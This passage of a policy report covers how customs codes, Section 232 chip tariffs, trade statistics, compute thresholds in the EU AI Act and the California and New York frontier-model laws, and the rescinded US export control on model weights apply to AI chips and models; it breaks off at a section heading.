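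On the third exclusion, Atlas argued that the boards were unfinished because they needed new firmware, the basic software stored on the board. The court accepted that they were logic boards but applied the "essential character" test from rule 2 and found them finished, because they already worked on arrival and Atlas wanted the new firmware to make them mine faster. Atlas therefore owed the 25% duty even though it had used the right code.

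An importer of AI accelerators could run into the same problem. Nvidia's data-centre chips generally have no display connector either, though some can render images for another machine to display. Their importer would have a better argument than Atlas had, but couldn't rely on the word "graphics" in "graphics processing unit".

### A rack from Taiwan, by way of Mexico

An importer can request a ruling on a product's tariff code before shipping it. Pegatron Technology Texas did so for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays that each hold four graphics processors and two central processors, for a total of 72 graphics processors. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) classified the rack under 8471.50.0150. This ten-digit code covers processing units categorized as "Other", and its ordinary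 duty is zero.

Pegatron mainly wanted to know the rack's origin. It had proposed the code, and the agency agreed in one sentence without working through the four conditions. The ruling is therefore decent evidence of how US customs treats AI racks, but it contains little analysis. Although the agency calls the product an AI server throughout, a rack of the same design used for weather forecasting would presumably get the same code.

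The agency gave the rack different origins under two sets of rules. The trays come from Taiwan, and workers in Mexico put them into the rack with cooling, power, a network switch and cables. For special tariffs, the agency decided that the rack comes from Taiwan, because the trays give it its character and assembly doesn't turn them into something new. But the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lists goods that count as North American if they arrive from a member country. The list includes "digital processing units" under 8471.50, and the agency held that the rack is such a unit.

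So the rack is Taiwanese under one test and North American under the other. Because the ordinary duty is already zero, the North American origin matters mainly for fees and for any special tariff that exempts goods covered by the agreement. The ruling does not decide which special tariffs apply.

### Two windows for two chips

Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026), imposes one such tariff, a 25% duty on "a very narrow category of semiconductors". Trump signed it on 14 January under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

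To find out whether the duty applies, an importer has to check the code, then the performance of the chip, then its use. The first two steps appear in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*. The product must belong in 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30, and it must be or contain a logic chip that fits one of two windows. The windows combine total processing performance (TPP), the speed score from the export control list, with memory bandwidth:

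- **First window:** TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second.
- **Second window:** TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The table below applies the windows to five chips. It uses the makers' published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, except in the last row, which is approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
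|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 4,800 | First window |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918 | 6,000 | Second window |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3,350 | Outside |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918 | 5,300 | Outside |
| Nvidia Blackwell chip in a GB300 rack | About 40,000 or more | 8,000 | Outside |

The H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H200, and the MI300X as fast as the MI325X, but the tariff doesn't cover the H100 or MI300X because their memory is slower. It doesn't cover Blackwell chips because their performance is too high. A tariff meant to cover AI chips in general would have no reason to stop at a TPP of 21,100, so the windows are better understood as a way to single out the H200 and MI325X without naming them.

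White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* draws the same conclusion about the two products and explains why the government chose them. Trump had said that the United States should receive 25% of the revenue from certain chip sales to China. The new licensing policy for chips such as the H200 requires laboratory testing in the United States. Most of these chips come from factories abroad, so they must enter the country for the test, and they owe the duty when they do. Importers can often recover duty on goods that they export again, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share at the import stage. (Whether that would satisfy a court is another matter.)

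A slower version of a chip can fall outside a narrow window. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a slower plug-in card, the H200 NVL, whose published speed of about 835 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 13,360, below the first window. Customs could argue that the card still falls within the window because the formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the chip, and the card contains the same chip as the faster version.

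The tariff's list of codes also omits heading 8542, where a chip imported on its own normally belongs. An H200 mounted on a board is subject to the duty, but the same chip without the board seems not to be, although the text refers to "a logic integrated circuit" as well as to articles that contain one. This may matter little in practice, because Nvidia sells the H200 on boards and in servers.

### Who is exempt

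The third step removes most imports that pass the first two. According to the White House, the duty applies to imports that don't help build up the American technology supply chain. The duty exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector, and the Secretary of Commerce can exempt other uses.

The US tariff schedule defines a "startup" as an emerging growth company under securities law, a category that includes companies with annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. It defines a "U.S. data center" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". The schedule uses the term AI only to describe this type of facility, and it doesn't define AI.

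A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power around 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips, before any allowance for cooling. Suppose the Texas company runs a 20-megawatt site and is too large to count as a start-up. If it imports nine H200 servers, with 72 chips in total, for $2.5 million, it owes $625,000 in duty because the servers fall in the first window and the data-centre exemption doesn't apply. If it buys a GB300 rack instead, it also gets 72 chips, each much faster, but owes nothing under this tariff because the chips are outside both windows.

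The company might still avoid the $625,000 by claiming a research and development use, which includes the systematic use of knowledge to produce "useful materials, devices, services or methods". Training a model for a customer arguably fits. White & Case point out that the instructions don't explain how importers should prove a use, though US customs requires records of actual use under some other provisions.

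Blackwell racks like Pegatron's and ordinary servers don't need the data-centre exemption to avoid the duty. The exemption matters today for large sites that import H200s or MI325Xs. For everyone else, its importance depends on whether it carries over to a wider tariff. Reporting on the tariff tends to overstate the exemption's effect. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid little or no duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the exemption.

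### The second phase

The proclamation describes such a tariff. Once trade negotiations end, the government may impose broader duties on semiconductors at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The proclamation also directed the Secretary of Commerce to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the existing tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that the report was still unpublished on 27 August.

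Around that time, news organisations began to report plans for the second phase. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* mentions a claim that the January exemption for data centres might end. The government had not set rates or exemption criteria, according to 정 (2026), in *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the aim of a broad tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States.

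If that is the design, the second phase will hardly need a test for AI chips. It would cover laptops as well as AI servers, and whether an importer pays the tariff would depend on where its supplier builds factories.

The technology industry is lobbying to keep the exemption and drop the 100-megawatt minimum. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that a 25% duty on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building data centres. It puts the loss in investment and output at about $180 billion a year, twice CCIA's June estimate. The increase comes partly from assuming a larger building programme, and the 25% rate is also an assumption, so the figure is a better guide to how much the industry is spending than to what the government will do.

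CCIA also worried that servers would fall under separate tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity. That now looks unlikely. 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that the notice for those tariffs excludes semiconductors, because section 232 already covers them, and also excludes IT equipment, whatever its use. No order for the second phase of the chip tariff appears to have come out by early December.

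### Counting "AI goods"

Economists who measure trade in AI hardware have to use the same codes. They usually list the six-digit codes that include goods the AI industry needs, then add up all the trade under them. The WTO's 2025 *World Trade Report* did this for "AI-enabling goods" and put the trade at $2.3 trillion for 2023. Its list runs from raw materials to finished equipment, and a chip for a washing machine counts the same as one for a data centre if both have the same code. For comparison, Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that covered most of 2023 was about $61 billion.

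The growth rate is a bigger problem than the level, because people read a rise in "AI goods" as a sign of an AI boom. Suppose a country imports 100 AI racks at $3 million each and 50,000 ordinary servers at $6,000 each, all under 8471.50. Each group is worth $300 million, so recorded imports of AI goods total $600 million. If companies replace their old office servers the next year and imports of ordinary servers double, recorded imports of AI goods grow by 50%, even though the country imports the same number of AI racks.

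The bias probably mattered less in 2025 and 2026, because AI servers accounted for so much of the growth in computer imports. The WTO reported in October 2025 that AI-related goods had produced nearly half of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of that year. Those goods surely contributed a large share, but the exact figure depends on which customs codes the WTO's economists counted as AI-related.

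Counting machines instead of dollars doesn't help much to identify AI hardware. According to CCIA, the number of digital processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to 3.5 times its 2019 level. These figures imply that the total value roughly tripled (0.91 × 3.5 ≈ 3.2). CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that their number has not grown.

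But a "unit" in 2025 may be very different from one in 2019. In the Pegatron ruling, eighteen trays enter Mexico under 8471.50 and leave as one finished rack under the same code. The number of units falls from eighteen to one, but the total computing power doesn't change. A higher average value per unit could therefore mean more expensive servers, more chips in each unit, or better chips, and the customs data alone can't show which.

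The country figures have a similar weakness. If the statistics record the rack as an import from Mexico, they attribute its Taiwanese-made trays to Mexico, and politicians looking at the trade deficit with Mexico may misread it.

Import declarations under the chip tariff can identify H200s and MI325Xs, but not the racks that companies are now mostly buying. Importers of goods under the tariff's three codes must declare whether a product falls in a window and which exemption they claim. But all products outside the windows share one code, 9903.79.02, which covers both the GB300 rack and cheap circuit boards for office computers.

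### Weights that arrive by download

The trade statistics also omit model weights that arrive over a network. When the American subsidiary in the earlier example sends its weights to Dublin, nobody files a customs declaration and nobody pays duty. Customs law deals with goods, and the HS is a list of physical things. The US tariff schedule expressly says that telecommunications transmissions are not goods. (Export control law takes a different approach and can treat sending a file abroad as an export.)

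If an employee flew to Dublin with the weights on a solid-state drive, the drive would be classified as a good under heading 8523. WTO rules let members value such a drive without counting the data on it, and many do. A $150 drive that holds a model worth $100 million would then count as $150 of trade. The Spanish retailer that uses the hiring tool in a browser imports no goods, since the weights never reach it.

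WTO members adopted a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions in 1998 and kept it in place for most of the period since, usually by extending it at their ministerial conferences. They never agreed on whether it covered only the act of transmission or also the content, such as a film or a program. India, South Africa and others objected that it cost poorer countries revenue as downloads replaced physical goods. The extension agreed in 2024 was to end no later than 31 March 2026.

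The moratorium has lapsed. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members again failed to settle the matter at a meeting that Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) dates to 5 and 6 October.

Sixty-seven members have a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce, whose text bans such duties between participants. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which other members have blocked, so the participants announced interim arrangements with the WTO's director-general as depositary, the official who receives ratifications. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the use of WTO institutions without the members' consent, not to the substance of the agreement. The United States insisted that it is "not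 a WTO agreement". At the October meeting, the United States criticised the director-general for accepting the role, and the EU defended her.

The lapse doesn't by itself impose a duty on downloads. A government that wanted to tax model weights would first need a tariff code for them. This is possible, since Indonesia created codes for software and other digital products in 2018, with a duty of zero. Many trade agreements would still forbid a duty above zero between their members.

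Customs officers would then have to value the file. Duties are normally a percentage of the price, and open-weight models are free. When a company sends a closed-weight model to its own subsidiary, there may be no price at all, and the officers would rely on the company to tell them about the transfer. Governments that want revenue from digital products mostly charge value-added tax on what customers pay, which doesn't require a customs code or a border crossing.

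## When does training compute bring a model under the law?

The EU, California and New York decide which AI models to regulate mainly by training compute. The EU has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the two states share one at 10^26. These laws can cover a model sent over the internet as a file of weights, although no customs code covers the file.

### Why regulate the model as well as the system?

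The EU AI Act's test of intended purpose doesn't suit a bare language model, which has no particular purpose until somebody builds a product on it. A flaw in one model can affect thousands of products, and the firms selling them usually can't fix it. If the Dublin firm had bought the model inside its hiring tool, it wouldn't know what data the model had learned from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the model's provider has duties partly because firms further down the chain need to understand the model to meet their own obligations.

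Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can mostly skip the documentation. That exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

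### The EU's line at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, but it gives no way to measure either. The Commission's guidelines provide a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (weights) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

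The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still count. A smaller model can also use more training compute than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

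At 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the model trained on the Texas rack is above the threshold, and it would be even if the chips averaged a more realistic 40% of full speed. If it is a general language model, its provider is the software firm that commissioned it and sells it inside the hiring tool, not the cloud company that trained it. The firm then has duties for the model as well as for the high-risk tool.

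### The presumption at 10^25

If a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. The threshold remains in the European Commission's *Article 51* as amended in July 2026, though the Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament and Council.

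A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider can therefore give notice months before it has a finished model to test.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help the argument, because the Commission reasons that a model that needs them still poses the risk. Benchmark scores well below those of the leading models might help, and this argument gets easier to make as a model ages, because the leading models keep improving.

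The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the threshold is only a starting point. Misjudging a model's status has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power on that date to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

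### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it a little further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The company's duties cover only the modification, unless the original posed systemic risk, in which case it takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

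If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that modifies the model above would then face a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, one third of the usual limit, because the original developer didn't disclose the compute.

On a literal reading, the rule can also leave nobody required to notify the Commission about a model that is over the systemic-risk line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the line. The second company isn't a provider because it used less than a third of the original amount, and the first company never crossed the line. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

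### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. "Foundation model" means much the same as the EU's "general-purpose AI model". A company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one, must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same threshold for reporting, and so did the short-lived export control on model weights.

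Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million because of opponents' concerns, and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

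Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford a compliance team, but it has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue test. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model exactly as California does but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance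 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers.

Both states count the computing power used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) worries that this could cover Airbnb if it fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model it uses, for customer service. That would require a version of Qwen trained with nearly 10^26 operations or more. Even then, the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that Airbnb would count only its own. But on that reading, a company could fine-tune a frontier model's open weights, sell a product nearly as capable as the original, and have no obligations under either law.

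### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training, counting repeats. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

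The examples below have roughly the dimensions of two open-weight Llama models that Meta released in 2024.

| | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 |
| EU, general-purpose (10^23) | Above | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk (10^25) | Below | Above |
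| California and New York (10^26) | Below | Below |

The smaller model is subject only to the basic EU duties. The larger is subject to the full set of EU duties, even if released under the most permissive open-source licence, but to none in California or New York. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including these two, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

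If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N in the formula counts only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With N = 37 billion and 14.8 trillion tokens, C is 3.3 × 10^24, the figure that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek.

The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. V3's 2.8 million chip-hours give the same total as the first method if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. Unlike the TPP score for chips, this count gives every operation the same weight, so training with 8-bit numbers saves time but doesn't lower the total.

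Estimates can be off by up to 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### How a model can outperform its compute

V3 came out five months after the largest Llama model and used about a twelfth of the compute. In DeepSeek's tests, it outperformed the Llama model on most benchmarks. Yet the Act presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but not for V3. Several techniques can let a model trained with less compute outperform one trained with more.

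**Better algorithms**, which include better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, get more out of each operation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the trend has held, a developer could match it today with around 4 × 10^23 FLOP. No law counts a better method as additional compute, and the Commission expressly excludes experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them.

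**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", using a fraction of the compute that went into the teacher. Generating a trillion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those tokens and nine trillion others takes another 4.8 × 10^23. If the developer keeps the teacher's answers private, the Commission counts both amounts towards the 10^25 threshold, 1.3 × 10^24 in all, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the teacher.

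California counts the compute used for changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which describes fine-tuning better than it describes distillation, where a new "student" model is trained from a "teacher". Curl thinks officials may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. If they don't, a company that trained a teacher above 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer, but it could release the student without the report that a frontier model requires. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original law expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The definition in the replacement law doesn't mention them.

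**Reinforcement learning** lets a model attempt problems with checkable answers and strengthens whatever led to the right ones. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model called R1 this way, and reported using about 5% as many chip-hours as V3 had needed. The share of problems it solved on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. All three laws count this computing, but 5% hardly moves the total. If an outside company had done the same to V3, it would have been far below the one-third limit, despite having changed the model's abilities more than most fine-tuning ever does. (Developers have since put much more computing into this stage, so the totals now reflect it better.)

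A trained model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer before it replies, for example by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying several approaches. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computing at run time. None of the three laws counts run-time computing.

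| What the developer does | EU, 10^25 line | California and New York, 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a more efficient training method | Not counted | Not counted |
| Starts from existing weights | Counted | Counted, though perhaps not against a new developer |
| Trains a teacher model | Not counted for the student | Unclear, probably not |
| Runs the teacher to write private training data | Counted | Unclear |
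| Applies reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Lets the finished model reason for longer | Not counted | Not counted |

### How good a proxy is it?

Training compute predicts capability when the models being compared differ greatly in compute. As developers add compute, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this as the reason compute became a reasonable proxy for capability. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP will almost always beat one trained with 10^22 by similar methods. The ranking is much less reliable when the difference is within a factor of ten or so, as with Llama and V3. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

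The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Of the three, compute predicts systemic risk least well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's legislators cite in SB 53, argues that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or for what, and advises against relying on compute alone.

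Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so that threshold no longer covered only a few leading models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would give an official count, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. No recent count seems to exist for 10^23, and one would be hard to make because many small developers can afford to train models above that threshold. Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25, which would put one of the best-known models of 2025 below California's 10^26 threshold.

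Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults but argue that the alternatives are harder to apply. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold spares everyone below it from having to prove that their model is harmless, which is a real benefit to a university lab.

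Developers can measure their own training compute more easily than outsiders can check it. The California report says that data-centre operators may be able to verify the total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to do so. A developer could attribute part of a large run's compute to a different model or to failed experiments.

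A crude measure is tolerable as a first filter if a finer test follows, as *Beyond Training* also argues. The EU has a second stage, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California and New York have no second stage, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside both state laws even if it can help somebody build a weapon. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature concedes that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation.

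California reviews its definitions every year, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify it. The department could recommend raising the 10^26 threshold as training runs grow, to keep the law aimed at the frontier, or lowering it to keep the law aimed at a fixed level of danger, which better algorithms reach with less compute each year. The statute calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which favours raising the threshold. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass.

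## Can model weights be put on an export control list?

From January 2025 to November 2026, the US export control list included an entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed-weight models. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and New York, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models by other means, and in October China proposed its own export controls. Any control on weights has to deal with files that people can send abroad over the internet and that some lawyers consider speech.

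### Software, technology and "published" material

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology. Technology is information, such as a jet engine blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending a controlled blueprint to Brazil over the internet is an export. Showing it to a Brazilian engineer in Ohio is a "deemed export" to Brazil, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

The EAR mostly don't apply to "published" software or technology, which the public can get and freely pass on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exclusion to a similar one in sanctions law and traces both to the First Amendment of the US Constitution, which protects free speech.

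Open weights are therefore outside the EAR, however capable the model is. A developer that needs a licence to send its closed weights to one customer in Brazil could legally publish them to the whole world, including foreign armies, without a licence. But if a developer lets anyone download the weights and forbids them to share copies, it may not have "published" the weights in the EAR's sense.

### The satellite-image control of 2020

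BIS made an early attempt to control AI software in January 2020, with an entry numbered 0D521. It covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. A program fell under the entry only if it did four things:

1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle.
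2. It adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on them.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry covered only programs with a graphical interface, so a program that did the same job through typed commands was not covered. The entry also applied to the training program but not to the resulting weights, so an exporter could arguably have sent abroad, without a licence, a network already trained to spot lorries.

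The number 0D521 belongs to a holding category for items that BIS wants to control quickly, before it settles on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use the same category to control advanced models once it can describe them by technical parameters.

### What 4E091 covered

The January 2025 framework applied export controls to the weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a rival could find or reconstruct a model's design and code fairly easily, but could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. Someone who has the weights can also remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to make a chemical weapon.

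The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Applications to export them faced a presumption of refusal, except for exports to 18 friendly places such as Ireland, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered there or in the United States could usually use a licence exception if they met security conditions. The software firm in Dublin could therefore have used the exception to receive the weights of such a model from its American subsidiary, unless its parent company was in Shanghai.

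The control also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a closed model above the threshold on chips that fell under the EAR, it would have needed a US licence to send its own weights to Cairo.

Unlike the EU's rules, 4E091 could count a teacher model's training towards its student. A developer had to add the teacher's training operations to the student's if more than 10% of the student's training used unpublished answers from a single teacher. If a developer trained a closed teacher with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then a small student with 5 × 10^24, mostly on such answers, the weights of both models would have been on the list. The rule covered students that had inherited dangerous abilities, but also students that hadn't learned much.

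Published weights were exempt, and so were many models derived from them. A company could train an open model further and keep the result private without coming under the entry, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. For example, if it added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model that had taken 9 × 10^25, the resulting closed model would be above 10^26 but need no licence.

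### How open models shrank the list

A second note to the entry exempted closed models that were behind the best open one. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. To apply this, an exporter needed a number N: the operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open model. A closed model trained with C operations was on the list only if

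C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

When somebody published a better open model, N rose. The table shows what would have happened to three invented closed models.

| N | Closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 | Closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 | Closed model trained with 9 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| 2 × 10^26 | Off | On the list | On the list |
| 5 × 10^26 | Off | Off | On the list |
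| 10^27 | Off | Off | Off |

To give exporters certainty, BIS let N rise but not fall. Otherwise, if a researcher published a method that halved the compute needed to match the best open model, N would halve too, and closed models that had dropped off the list would return to it. New closed models could still join the list if their developers used enough compute, so at any time the entry covered roughly the models between the best open one and the best closed one. A Chinese laboratory could have narrowed the American list by releasing the weights of a better open model.

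In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the clause had no effect at first. The clause is sensible in principle, but BIS measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and a closed model with a middling average score could still be the best at breaking into computers.

The clause also compared models by compute, although BIS, in explaining it, referred to models that were "less powerful". Suppose N is 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer with secret, more efficient methods might build the world's best model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations and not need a licence. A less efficient developer that used 4 × 10^26 operations to build a model worse than the best open one would still need a licence.

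### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the framework. On 13 May, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The department wrote in the web version of the release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF version that it had "initiated" one.

The difference mattered because an agency can't repeal a regulation by press release. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told GAO that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the framework was a rule, which the department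 should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. But GAO can't overturn an agency's policy, and the department still didn't enforce the framework.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the control list entry for closed model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that created section 744.24 on remote access to chips. For a year and a half before that, the list still included a worldwide licence requirement for closed weights, and developers had to know from a press release that they could ignore it. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, under which unlisted items can need a licence for embargoed countries or for certain military uses.

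### The June 2026 letter

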